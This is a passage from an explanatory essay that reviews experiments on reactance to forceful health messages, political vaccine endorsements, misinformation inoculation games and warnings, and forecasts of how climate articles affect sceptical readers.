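*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 146 effect sizes from 33 studies. Controlling language increased reactance compared with milder language (r = 0.20, or about 0.4 SD for two groups of equal size). Describing the gains from following advice rather than the losses from ignoring it made no significant difference to reactance.

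A second meta-analysis, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), covered 35 health studies with 10,658 people. It broadly supported Brehm's sequence, although results varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost, reports that the meta-analysis consistently linked reactance to less persuasion, but relatively weakly.

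*Message effects on psychological reactance* puts numbers on both links. Controlling language has a correlation of 0.21 with anger, and anger has a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. Multiplying them gives the effect that controlling language should have on persuasion by making people angry:

$$0.21 \times (-0.23) \approx -0.05$$

The same calculation for negative thoughts gives $0.17 \times (-0.18) \approx -0.03$. The correlation of −0.05 for anger corresponds to a difference of about 0.10 SD between two groups of equal size. Anger and negative thoughts overlap, so adding the two results would probably count some of the effect twice, but even the sum, −0.08, corresponds to only about 0.16 SD.

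This calculation assumes straight-line relationships and treats the two correlations as if they came from the same people, although they come from partly different sets of results. It also leaves out other ways forceful language might help or harm persuasion, such as by making the advice clearer. The most doubtful assumption is that anger causes the resistance. People who already reject the advice are more likely to get angry at it and to remain unpersuaded, so the correlation between anger and persuasion may partly reflect their earlier views. If so, the effect through anger would be smaller still, but imprecise measurement of anger could also hide some of the effect.

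### Worse than a gentler message, or worse than silence?

A forceful message can be less persuasive than a gentle one and still work better than no message. In the earlier invented example, uncorrected readers rated their belief in the apricot claim at 6.0 on average and corrected readers rated it at 5.0, with an SD of 2.5. Suppose that correction was gentle, and a forceful version would be 0.10 SD, or 0.25 points, less effective. Readers of the forceful version would then average 5.25. The writer should prefer the gentle version, but the forceful one would still lower belief by 0.75 points compared with no correction.

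*Message effects on psychological reactance* compared more controlling messages with less controlling ones, so its estimates for language can't show backfire in the sense of a message having a worse effect than no message. Yet Hong Kong Baptist University's press release about the research, *Ditch the directives*, has "why bossy messaging backfires" in its headline.

*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) randomly assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to three groups. One group read a controlling article that used shame and words like "must". Another read an article that acknowledged how hard distancing was, explained the reasons for it and stressed the reader's choice. The third read nothing. Everyone then rated statements about the recommendations, such as whether they "make me feel like I want to do exactly the opposite".

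Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that the controlling article would do worse than no message. It did worse on one measure. People who read it were more inclined to keep their distance out of guilt or fear of disapproval, which the researchers regard as a poorer kind of motivation (4.68 on a seven-point scale, against 4.34 with no message). But it made no meaningful difference to defiance or intentions. Defiance averaged 2.79 out of 7 both for people who read the controlling article and for people who read nothing, compared with 2.54 for those who read the gentler article. Intentions to keep a distance over the next week averaged 5.54 out of 7 after the controlling article and 5.60 after no message.

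Most participants were already keeping their distance, felt little defiance and had seen many similar messages, so one more article may have had little chance of doing harm. The researchers also separately analyzed 1,981 people who took part within a month of new restrictions in their country. In this group, the controlling article did raise defiance, by 0.42 points compared with no message. (One sentence in the paper contradicts this, but the increase appears in both the detailed results and the discussion.) Even in this group, the researchers found no difference in people's intentions.

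### Annoyed readers who don't move away

A message can provoke reactance without telling people what to do. In an experiment with 1,051 Polish adults, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, asked one group whether they knew that 97% of medical scientists consider COVID-19 vaccines safe and effective. A control group read about scientists' agreement on brushing teeth. The vaccine message raised reactance by 0.42 points, or a little under half an SD. Some of that difference may come from the topic, since brushing teeth is rarely controversial.

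The message also raised people's estimates of how many scientists support the vaccines by about 10 percentage points. Their attitudes to vaccination and their intentions to get vaccinated didn't change significantly in either direction. Reactance could have cancelled out a benefit, but Czarnek and Kossowska found no sign that people with more reactance changed their attitudes differently. They hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. In an earlier experiment, they tried acknowledging that public opinion was divided before giving the 97% figure, and this worked no better than the plain message.

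Reactance seemed to reduce the effect of messages about alcohol and cancer in one study. *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk messages* (Rohde, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared confident statements such as "Drinking alcohol causes cancer" with versions that added "may". The 799 American participants rated how certain and strong the link was. Rohde and colleagues estimate that without reactance, the confident wording would have raised these ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Reactance reduced that gain by 0.11, to 0.43. When participants rated how likely it is that alcohol causes cancer, reactance reduced a gain of 0.37 by 0.13, or about a third.

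The confident wording annoyed people more but persuaded them more. Someone who chose the "may" version to avoid annoying readers would have left them less aware of the risk. The advantage of confident wording was smaller among heavy drinkers. But it annoyed them about as much as it annoyed everyone else, so extra annoyance can't explain the whole difference.

These estimates probably exaggerate the harm that reactance did. One of the three statements used to measure it was "The health effect in this message is overblown". Anyone who doubts that alcohol causes cancer is likely to agree with that, even if they feel no threat to their freedom. Rohde and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish that reactance lowered the ratings. Their experiment also had no group without a message, so it can't show backfire.

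### Endorsements that lowered vaccination intentions

Forceful wording has backfired in at least one experiment. In *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure*, a highly threatening message in favour of recycling left people with worse attitudes to recycling, and less intention to do it, than people in the control group. But the experiment divided 143 people among five groups, or about 29 in each if the groups were equal. With groups that small, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups' averages by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

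There is much more evidence on political endorsements. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 American survey respondents. In several of them, respondents said how likely they were to accept a COVID-19 vaccine. In the endorsement experiments, everyone read a short description of the vaccine, and everyone except the control group also read that a particular person or group had endorsed it.

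The table shows some of the results. The 95% confidence intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Message | Date and audience | Change in favourable answers (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by Donald Trump | October 2020, all adults | −9.2 | −14.3 to −4.1 |
| Endorsed by Anthony Fauci | October 2020, all adults | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| Endorsed by Joe Biden | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | −9.7 | −16.8 to −2.6 |
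| Endorsed by Barack Obama | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | −10.9 | −17.8 to −4.0 |
| Details of how contagious the virus had become | September 2021, unvaccinated adults | −1.0 | −3.5 to 1.5 |
| Information about a winter surge and boosters | Autumn 2022, vaccinated adults without a booster | +8.3 | 5.8 to 10.8 |

In October 2020, Trump was president and running for re-election. His endorsement of the vaccine lowered people's average intention to get vaccinated, with intentions falling among Democrats and rising among strong Republicans. An endorsement from Fauci, a government infectious-disease expert, raised intentions by similar amounts across the parties. When people read that both men had endorsed the vaccine, both the average drop and the split between the parties disappeared.

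Endorsements from Biden and Obama lowered vaccination intentions among unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans, which surprised Baxter-King and colleagues. By then many Americans had been able to get a vaccine, so the Democrats who hadn't may have felt little loyalty to their party. Or people may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. The researchers didn't measure reactance, and neither explanation requires it. People can distrust a vaccine because it is being promoted without feeling that anyone has threatened their freedom.

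Plain information raised intentions in some experiments and had no clear effect in others, but it did not produce a similar reversal. Its effects did not differ significantly between the parties. The comparison with endorsements isn't entirely fair, because the successful booster messages went to people who had already accepted a vaccine. Among unvaccinated adults, extra details about the virus had almost no effect, though that is still better than a ten-point fall.

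Researchers asked 10,298 unvaccinated people to imagine an outing, such as a meal or a concert, and told some of them that the venue required proof of vaccination. The requirement slightly raised people's willingness to get vaccinated for most of the outings and had no clear effect for concerts. This result is especially hard to reconcile with a simple version of reactance theory, because a requirement restricts freedom more than any choice of words could.

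All these outcomes are stated intentions, and someone who dislikes Trump may answer "very unlikely" on a survey and get the vaccine anyway. The researchers also didn't register their analyses in advance, because they had to design the experiments quickly. Still, the estimates for Trump and Obama are more than three standard errors from zero and come from large groups, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

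### Reversals outside surveys

Researchers have also looked for backfire in what people do. In *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines*, Griffiths, Boivin and colleagues (2024) recorded 10,734 sales from two hospital vending machines over 90 days. Every six days, they randomly chose whether the healthier snacks in each machine had no label, a "lighter choices" label or an "NHS lighter choices" label with the logo of Britain's health service.

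Overall, the labels made no difference to sales. But when customers paid by card at the machine in the emergency department, the NHS label raised sales, mostly of unhealthy snacks. The researchers call this a backfire effect and suggest three explanations, none of which they tested. People who had waited hours for treatment may have resented advice from the NHS, seeing healthy options may have made customers feel they had already done something for their health, or the label may have made the healthy snacks sound less tasty.

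The increase may be due to chance. It appeared in one of four combinations of machine and payment method, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Even if the labels had no effect, four independent tests would have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one significant result. Reactance is also an odd explanation for an increase limited to people paying by card, since people paying cash at the same machine had presumably been waiting just as long.

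National campaigns are even harder to judge. Baxter-King and colleagues mention a report by the US radio programme *Marketplace* on anti-drug messages from the 1980s, the era of "Just Say No". The report concluded that there was "no good evidence" that the messages changed behaviour, and that they may have led more teenagers to try drugs by making drug use seem illicit.

Testing such a claim requires teenagers who didn't see the campaign, but few teenagers miss a national television campaign. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* instead uses a survey that followed young Americans over time, and relates what they remembered of two anti-smoking campaigns to their later beliefs and smoking. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because a teenager who is curious about drugs may both pay more attention to anti-drug advertisements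 and be more likely to try drugs, which would make a harmless campaign look harmful. Earlier research on anti-smoking campaigns for young people generally found that they could reduce smoking, so telling teenagers not to do something doesn't usually backfire.

### What the wording reveals in advance

A rater who saw only the text of these messages could have predicted some of the annoyance, because phrases like "you must" and "it is impossible to deny" are easy to spot and raise reactance on average. Predicting how much reactance a message will cause is harder. According to Petrova's account of Ma and colleagues' work, the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. In the alcohol study, the more annoying wording was also more persuasive, so a correct prediction of annoyance would have been a bad guide to the outcome.

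It would have been almost impossible to predict the endorsements' effects from their wording, because only the endorser's name changed. The same sentence lowered intentions to get vaccinated when it named Trump and raised them when it named Fauci. Someone who knew each reader's party could have predicted the partisan split over Trump, since earlier research had found that people often turn against policies the other party supports. But party wouldn't have been enough to predict how unvaccinated Democrats would react to Obama. The date and audience also mattered. Fauci's endorsement raised intentions among adults overall in October 2020, but among adults still unvaccinated the following spring, the estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

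Specialists wrongly predicted one backfire and failed to predict another. The researchers who ran the social-distancing experiment expected a controlling message to make people more defiant and less willing to keep their distance than no message would, but in the full sample it had neither effect. Baxter-King and colleagues didn't expect Democratic presidents to put off Democrats, but the presidents did.

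## Experiments on inoculation and warnings

People can also counter false claims before anyone hears them, by inoculating people against misleading arguments. Inoculation usually lowers belief in false headlines, so it looks successful to a rater who checks only those. But in some experiments, inoculation and other warnings about misinformation also made people doubt true headlines.

### From toothbrushing to browser games

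The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccines that contain a weakened virus. He chose beliefs that few people had ever heard disputed, such as the value of brushing your teeth after meals. Some participants read arguments supporting the belief, while others read weak arguments against it and refutations of them. When they later read a stronger attack, those who had seen the refutations held on to the belief better than those who had read only supporting arguments.

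An inoculation against the apricot claim might first warn people that sellers will try to convince them that the seeds cure cancer. It would then give a weak version of the sellers' argument, such as "they're natural, so they can't hurt you", and refute it by explaining that the seeds can cause cyanide poisoning. The warning should make people feel that someone could change their mind, a feeling researchers call threat. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, a 2026 review, describes threat as a threshold, meaning that people need to feel enough of it to start defending themselves, but more threat doesn't necessarily make them more resistant.

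Many newer inoculations teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of refuting a particular claim. In Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, players learn six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories, by spreading false stories to win followers. A shorter game, Go Viral!, covers misinformation about COVID-19. Google and its partners used the same approach in videos of under a minute. These reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections, according to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026).

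### Doubting false headlines or doubting everything

Suppose one of these lessons makes the apricot user distrust alarming posts about health. The user may stop believing that doctors are hiding a cancer cure, but may also dismiss the official warning about cyanide because it is alarming too. The lesson hasn't backfired on its target belief, but a rater who asks only about the cure will miss the second-order effect, which is the new distrust of true warnings.

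Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two reasons why someone might reject more false headlines. Discrimination is the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call headlines true, or to call them false. In the theory, a reader calls a headline true if it seems true enough to pass a cutoff. A reader who raises the cutoff will reject more false headlines and more true ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

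Let $H$ be the share of true headlines that someone calls true, and $F$ the share of false headlines that they call true. If the impressions from true and false headlines follow bell curves of equal width, a standard measure of discrimination is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A score of 0 means that the person can't tell true from false at all. One measure of response bias is

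$$B''_D = \frac{(1-H)(1-F) - HF}{(1-H)(1-F) + HF}$$

which runs from −1 for someone who calls everything true to +1 for someone who calls everything false. The table compares two invented lessons.

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Discrimination ($d'$) | Response bias ($B''_D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.68 |
| After a lesson that makes people suspicious | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.00 |
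| After a lesson that improves their judgment | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.40 |

Both lessons reduce belief in false headlines from 50% to 31%. But the suspicious readers also accept fewer true headlines (69% instead of 84%), and their ability to tell true from false hasn't changed. Many researchers subtract the percentage of false headlines accepted from the percentage of true ones, but this doesn't fully separate suspicion from better judgment. Among the suspicious readers, the difference grows from 34 to 38 points, which looks like a small improvement in judgment.

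The bias score rises after both lessons, so a rise alone doesn't prove that people have become suspicious of true headlines. Interpreting it also requires the discrimination score.

The harm suspicion does depends on how much of what people normally read is true. If 95 of the next 100 headlines are true, the suspicious readers will reject about 14 more true headlines and only one more false headline.

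### Do the games improve judgment?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five papers on the games Go Viral! and Bad News. The original researchers had mostly compared average ratings before and after the game. In two of the papers, they had collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of the main analysis or didn't report them.

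Participants had rated headlines on seven-point scales, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treated each point on the scale as a possible cutoff and calculated $H$ and $F$ at each. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination. The area equals the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

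One of the reanalysed experiments compared 96 people who played Bad News with 102 who played Tetris. Among the Bad News players, discrimination rose from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could easily be due to chance, while response bias rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Neither score changed significantly among the Tetris players. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found similar results in most of the other data. They concluded that the games made people more inclined to call any headline false, but no better at telling which headlines were false.

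The exception was the largest dataset, in which discrimination rose from 0.88 to 0.91 among 13,564 people who played Bad News online. But they rated only five headlines, and the two true ones came from major news events. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) notes that players rated these two close to the top of the scale even before the game. Because people were already sure about them, these headlines are a poor test of whether the game makes people doubt true news.

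Most of the other experiments were small. Discrimination often rose slightly among people who played the games, but a group of 50 or 100 players is too small to show whether such a rise is real. Pooling many experiments makes small improvements easier to detect. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall.

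The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this result persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Pooling reduces errors due to chance, but not errors that the experiments share. If the false headlines were unrealistically easy to recognise once someone knew the techniques, people could do better on the test without getting better at judging real news. An earlier meta-analysis, by Lu and colleagues in 2023, drew on a wider range of studies and also found a small improvement (0.20 SD). But *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises serious concerns about Lu and colleagues' methods.

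The choice of headlines can also create an apparent improvement if the later headlines are easier to judge. In a 2023 study of 1,002 people in India, Iyengar and colleagues found that discrimination improved by 0.45 SD after Bad News. Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so easier headlines may explain the improvement. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, but reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly overall. Discrimination didn't improve even among those who saw the original order, so easier headlines can't be the whole explanation for the earlier result. The second study was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.30 SD, but could have missed a much smaller one.

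Seabrooke and colleagues suggest why a game like this might not help. The game teaches people to spot false news but hardly mentions how to recognise true news, and some of the techniques it teaches, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. Other researchers have added exercises that tell players which headlines they judged correctly, and these appear to slightly improve players' ability to tell true news from false.

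Inoculation therefore plausibly improves discrimination slightly, at least on the kinds of headlines and posts that researchers use. There is less evidence that it does so for ordinary news. The extra suspicion that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found may be specific to certain games and headlines, since it didn't appear in the larger pooled analysis.

### Warnings that lower belief in true claims

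Warnings without inoculation can have the same side effect. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging the news or news coverage about misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

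In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician behind a false claim lowered the ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and those of true claims by 0.11. The drop for true claims was a side effect, about a third as large as the drop for false ones. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation did worse, lowering ratings by 0.14 points for false claims and 0.13 for true ones. In Poland, such coverage made people worse at telling true claims from false. None of the messages had a statistically significant effect in Hong Kong.

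Hoes and colleagues didn't test inoculation, though tips on spotting fake news resemble it. Stafford nevertheless describes their study as independent evidence that inoculation increases suspicion without improving discrimination. In the United States, both kinds of fact-check widened the gap between the ratings of true and false claims. As in the invented example, a wider gap isn't conclusive evidence of better discrimination, but a fall of 0.35 for false claims against 0.11 for true ones is hard to describe as doubt about everything.

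When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, both the extra doubt about true claims and the reduced belief in false ones had disappeared. A single warning may therefore do little lasting harm or good. People who see such warnings every week might respond differently, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Tests in social media feeds and over time

Inoculation can also improve survey answers without changing what people do online. Biddlestone and colleagues showed 19,735 people aged 45 and over in 12 European countries either one of the election videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Those who saw an election video became slightly better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones and made somewhat better decisions about which to share. The effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 SD. But participants rated the posts soon after learning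 what to look for, and they only said what they would be willing to share.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed people a simulated feed where they could like and share posts. Partway through, some watched a video about emotional manipulation. The video clearly reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts in only one of four experiments (3,832 people in total), by 0.16 SD. The feed in that experiment contained only artificial posts designed to test this one technique. The effect disappeared when the researchers added artificial posts that used other techniques, or filled the feed with real tweets. Emotional tweets aren't necessarily manipulative, so people may have been right to keep sharing some of the real ones. Even so, the results support Stafford's concern that a lesson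 might work only on test material that closely matches it.

A trial on the real Twitter/X was less informative. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 users with advertisements containing either an inoculation video or an unrelated one. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. However, the platform showed the videos to only about 7.5% of the targeted users, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. If the inoculation video had led its viewers to share 10% fewer unreliable links, the average for everyone targeted would have fallen by only about 0.75%. The researchers could also get statistically significant results in opposite directions by changing how many hours they analysed.

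How long inoculation lasts depends on the format. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people that tested texts, videos and the game Bad News. One text prepared readers for a misleading petition that suggests scientists disagree about human-caused global warming. Readers who saw only the petition lowered their estimate of the share of scientists who agree from 84% to 80%. Readers who saw the petition after the inoculation text raised their estimate from 85% to 92%. The text's benefit over no inoculation was 0.74 SD immediately, 0.38 SD after about eight days and 0.28 SD after 29 days. Videos could also remain effective for a month.

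The effect of Bad News faded faster. The game lowered the perceived reliability of misleading posts by 0.78 SD immediately after play, but by only 0.24 SD nine days later, when the effect was no longer statistically significant. These figures cover only misleading posts, so they don't show whether better judgment or general suspicion was wearing off. Across the formats, how much people remembered of the lesson best predicted how long the protection lasted.

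### Forecasting a side effect

A rater's prediction that a warning "will work" could be correct for false claims but not for true ones, and it might no longer hold after a month. To make a testable forecast, the rater has to specify the outcome and when it will be measured. No raters, experts or members of the public were asked to predict side effects in these studies, so the results can't show how well people would predict them.

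The closest evidence comes from the researchers' own predictions. Biddlestone and colleagues registered six predictions before their experiment, all about benefits, and left open whether the videos would make people more sceptical. Hoes and colleagues rewrote each type of message, for example by having fact-checks focus on the claim instead of the person who made it, and predicted that the new versions would cause less doubt about true information. In almost every comparison, the new versions did no better than the old ones. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed what their version emphasised, but the new versions did no better among those who passed.

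## A direct test: predicted backfire among climate sceptics

After Sinclair and other researchers tested ways to motivate people who already accept that the climate is changing, Loh and Ren published a commentary that raised the possibility of backfire among those who deny it, as Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) recount in *Reply to Loh and Ren*. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked people to forecast how news articles about climate change would affect sceptical readers, then tested those forecasts in a randomised experiment.

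### From 1,350 articles to 60

The researchers started with 3.6 million English-language news articles from 1990 to 2020 that mentioned climate change or global warming. From a random sample of these, they kept articles of up to 500 words that mentioned the subject in the title or first three sentences, then picked 1,350 at random for people to rate.

Two Democrats and two Republicans rated how each article might change the beliefs of three imaginary readers: one who supports climate action, one who is indifferent and one who opposes it. Tohidi and colleagues asked about all three partly because sceptics might have felt unfairly targeted by questions about sceptics alone and answered dishonestly.

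The researchers also sorted these raters by their own views into sceptics, moderates and advocates (people who favour climate action). For each group, they kept the articles, about 20 in all, that the group thought most likely to persuade the opposed reader. The resulting 60 articles ranged from statistics to moral arguments and personal stories.

A new group of 795 people then made the forecasts. They scored the articles from −10 to +10 for the same three kinds of reader, giving a negative score when they expected an article to backfire. Thirty people scored each article, about ten from each group.

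For the experiment, the researchers recruited 1,000 American climate sceptics and analysed the answers of 935. A randomly chosen two-thirds read one of the 60 articles, and the rest read an unrelated article about space exploration or investment in education. Everyone then answered 12 questions on their beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies and intended actions. They could also give part of their bonus payment to an organisation that supports climate policies or one that opposes them.

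### What the forecasters expected

The table shows the average forecasts, in SDs.

| Imagined reader | Forecast by sceptics | Forecast by moderates | Forecast by advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | +1.26 | +1.17 | +1.42 |
| Moderate | +0.35 | +0.71 | +0.94 |
| Sceptic | −0.52 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

Sceptics, moderates and advocates all thought the articles would persuade advocates and moderates. Sceptics expected the articles to backfire among sceptical readers, while moderates and advocates expected roughly no effect on them (−0.09 and −0.04, neither significantly different from zero).

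The sizes of these forecasts can't be compared with the experiment's results, because the table uses the SD of the forecasters' scores and the experiment uses the SD of the readers' attitudes. For example, if the forecasters' scores average −2 with an SD of 4, the forecast is −0.5 SD, but that doesn't show how far they think a reader would move on a question about climate change. The directions can still be compared, because zero means "no change" on both scales.

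### What the articles did

Sceptics who read a climate article became 0.230 SD more concerned about climate change than those who read an unrelated one (p < 0.001). The sceptical forecasters had predicted the wrong direction, and the other forecasters had missed the effect. It was fairly large for this subject. Tohidi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 experiments on climate attitudes that found an average effect of 0.08 SD.

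The articles had no detectable average effect on policy support, intended actions or donations. An index that weights these three outcomes and beliefs equally rose by 0.072 SD (p = 0.013). If the index is a plain average of the four scores, beliefs account for $0.230/4 \approx 0.058$ SD of that rise, or about 80%. The index therefore adds little to the finding about beliefs.

Moderates and advocates were thus roughly right about three of the four outcomes. It isn't entirely clear whether the forecasts were about belief or policy support, because the first raters judged changes in belief, while Tohidi and colleagues describe the sceptics' later forecasts as predicting stronger opposition to climate policies. The sceptics' forecast was wrong either way, since the articles didn't reduce average support for those policies.

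The researchers offer two explanations for why beliefs changed but the other outcomes didn't. The articles mostly described how serious climate change is, with little about policies or what readers could do. It's also possible that some people doubt climate change because they don't want to act on it, in which case weakening the doubt wouldn't make them act. In *Climate Communication Works*, a statement from the University of Mannheim, the team adds that changing behaviour might take repeated exposure, which they didn't test.

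Some of the change in beliefs may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find and answering accordingly. Tohidi and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain their results. Still, participants lost nothing by ticking a more worried answer, and the one outcome that involved real money didn't change. The researchers also measured beliefs straight after participants had finished reading, and the effects of corrections and arguments usually fade.

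The researchers hid where each article came from so readers would respond only to its content. A sceptic who saw the name of a distrusted newspaper might have reacted worse, just as the endorser's name made a large difference to the vaccine messages. People outside an experiment can also skip articles they expect to dislike, though there is some evidence that sceptics who choose to engage can be persuaded too. In *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) used a language model to rewrite the headlines of climate science articles. The new headlines led participants, especially the most sceptical, to bookmark and upvote more articles, and those who engaged as a result moved towards the scientific consensus.

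### Strong sceptics

The forecasters had imagined a reader who opposes climate action, but the experiment also included people with milder doubts. This mismatch may explain some of the difference between the forecasts and the results. Tohidi and colleagues later divided the participants into weak and strong sceptics, which they hadn't planned to do. Among weak sceptics, the articles raised concern about climate change by 0.28 SD and the overall index by 0.11 SD. Among strong sceptics, the effect on beliefs was smaller but still positive, and the index didn't change.

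Two of the published figures for these subgroups can't be right. One is a 1.3 SD rise in policy support among weak sceptics. That alone would raise the index, an average of four parts, by more than 0.3 SD, about three times the reported rise. The other is a 1.15 SD rise in strong sceptics' beliefs, which the researchers describe as smaller than the 0.28 SD rise among weak sceptics. Misplaced decimal points could explain both errors, but the correct values are uncertain.

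For strong sceptics, a forecast of no overall change was about right. The results didn't support the forecast of backfire, though a null result in a subgroup can't rule out a small one.

Tohidi and colleagues had also predicted that the articles would provoke negative emotions. Participants rated ten emotions at the end of the survey, and their ratings showed no significant change across the whole sample. Strong sceptics reported slightly more negative emotion (0.17 SD, p = 0.071), and the gap between their negative and positive emotions widened by 0.23 SD (p = 0.044). This is weak evidence, since the first result isn't significant at the usual threshold and the second only just is.

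The researchers suggest that staying calm may have helped most readers change their minds, while negative emotions kept strong sceptics from doing so. But strong sceptics might have resisted the articles anyway, and felt worse because they disagreed with them. As in the Polish vaccine experiment, a message could annoy people somewhat without shifting their views in the opposite direction.

### Why sceptics misjudged other sceptics

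Sceptics' average forecast about fellow sceptics was the furthest from the truth. Tohidi and colleagues had predicted that sceptics would make the most accurate forecasts, because they share values and experiences with fellow sceptics and can imagine their own reactions. A chatbot developer might use similar reasoning to ask people who believe in apricot seeds how other believers would react to a correction.

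The researchers tentatively suggest that sceptics misjudge their own group's norms. They draw on You and Lee (2024), who argue in *Explanations of and interventions against affective polarization* that people shift towards what they think their group believes, and are often wrong about what that is. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate how extreme their group is because they want it to be distinct from other groups and think its most outspoken members are typical. A sceptic who pictures a combative public figure might expect other sceptics to be much harder to persuade than they are.

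You and Lee's own evidence is about hostility between parties. They asked 237 Democrats and Republicans how warmly they felt towards the other party, and how warmly they thought the average member of their own party felt. Members of both parties overestimated how cold their own side was towards the other.

There is also evidence that people make this kind of mistake about climate change. In *Is information enough?*, Pompeo and Serdarevic (2021) asked American Republicans to guess how many of 100 Republicans in an earlier survey agreed that climate change is happening, and offered a $10 voucher for the closest guess. The average guess was 54%, but the true figure was about 76%. People who often discussed climate change made smaller errors.

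This explanation has some gaps. Tohidi and colleagues didn't measure what their forecasters thought other sceptics believed. And someone who thinks sceptics are extreme might expect no effect rather than backfire.

A mistaken view of other sceptics doesn't directly explain why sceptics were also the most pessimistic group about moderate readers. Other people misjudge public opinion on climate change too. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 80–90% of the 6,119 Americans surveyed underestimated how many Americans are concerned about climate change and support major policies to limit it. If nearly everyone makes this mistake, it can't by itself explain why sceptics made gloomier forecasts than advocates.

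Another possibility is that sceptics disliked the articles and assumed that readers like themselves would reject them. They expected the articles to have a large effect on advocates, so they weren't giving every article a low score. But Coppock's experiments showed that people can dislike a message and still shift their views towards it.

Researchers could test the explanation about norms by telling a random half of the sceptical forecasters what other sceptics believe. If a mistaken view of the group causes the pessimism, that half should make less pessimistic forecasts. Pompeo and Serdarevic did something similar by telling some Republicans what share of their party accepts climate change. Those Republicans were then more likely to think that their party accepted it, but no more likely to authorise a $1 donation to an environmental group.

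### Predicting which articles would work best

Forecasters who are too pessimistic about every article could still know which ones are most persuasive. Tohidi and colleagues looked for this ability in two ways.

First, the researchers compared articles grouped by forecast. Both sceptics and advocates predicted that 35 of the articles would backfire among sceptics, yet as a group these articles were persuasive. For another 21, sceptics predicted backfire (−0.54 SD on average) and advocates predicted persuasion (+0.19 SD). These were persuasive too, and the researchers take this as a sign that advocates were relatively accurate. But the two sets had similar effects, so the articles that advocates expected to persuade did not clearly work better than the ones they expected to backfire.

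The researchers also compared each article's forecast with its measured effect on the overall index, using the equation

$$\text{actual effect} = a + b \times \text{predicted effect}$$

Here $a$ is the actual effect of an article that forecasters expected to have no effect, and $b$ is how much the actual effect rises as the forecast rises. For all three groups of forecasters, $a$ was significantly above zero, which fits the finding that they were too pessimistic. The estimates of $b$ were close to zero and not significant, so the articles that forecasters expected to work better didn't tend to do so.

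This is much weaker evidence than the finding about the average direction, which compares about 620 people who read a climate article with about 310 who didn't. Each article had only about ten readers. With an SD of 1, the average across ten people has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, which is larger than the average effect on beliefs.

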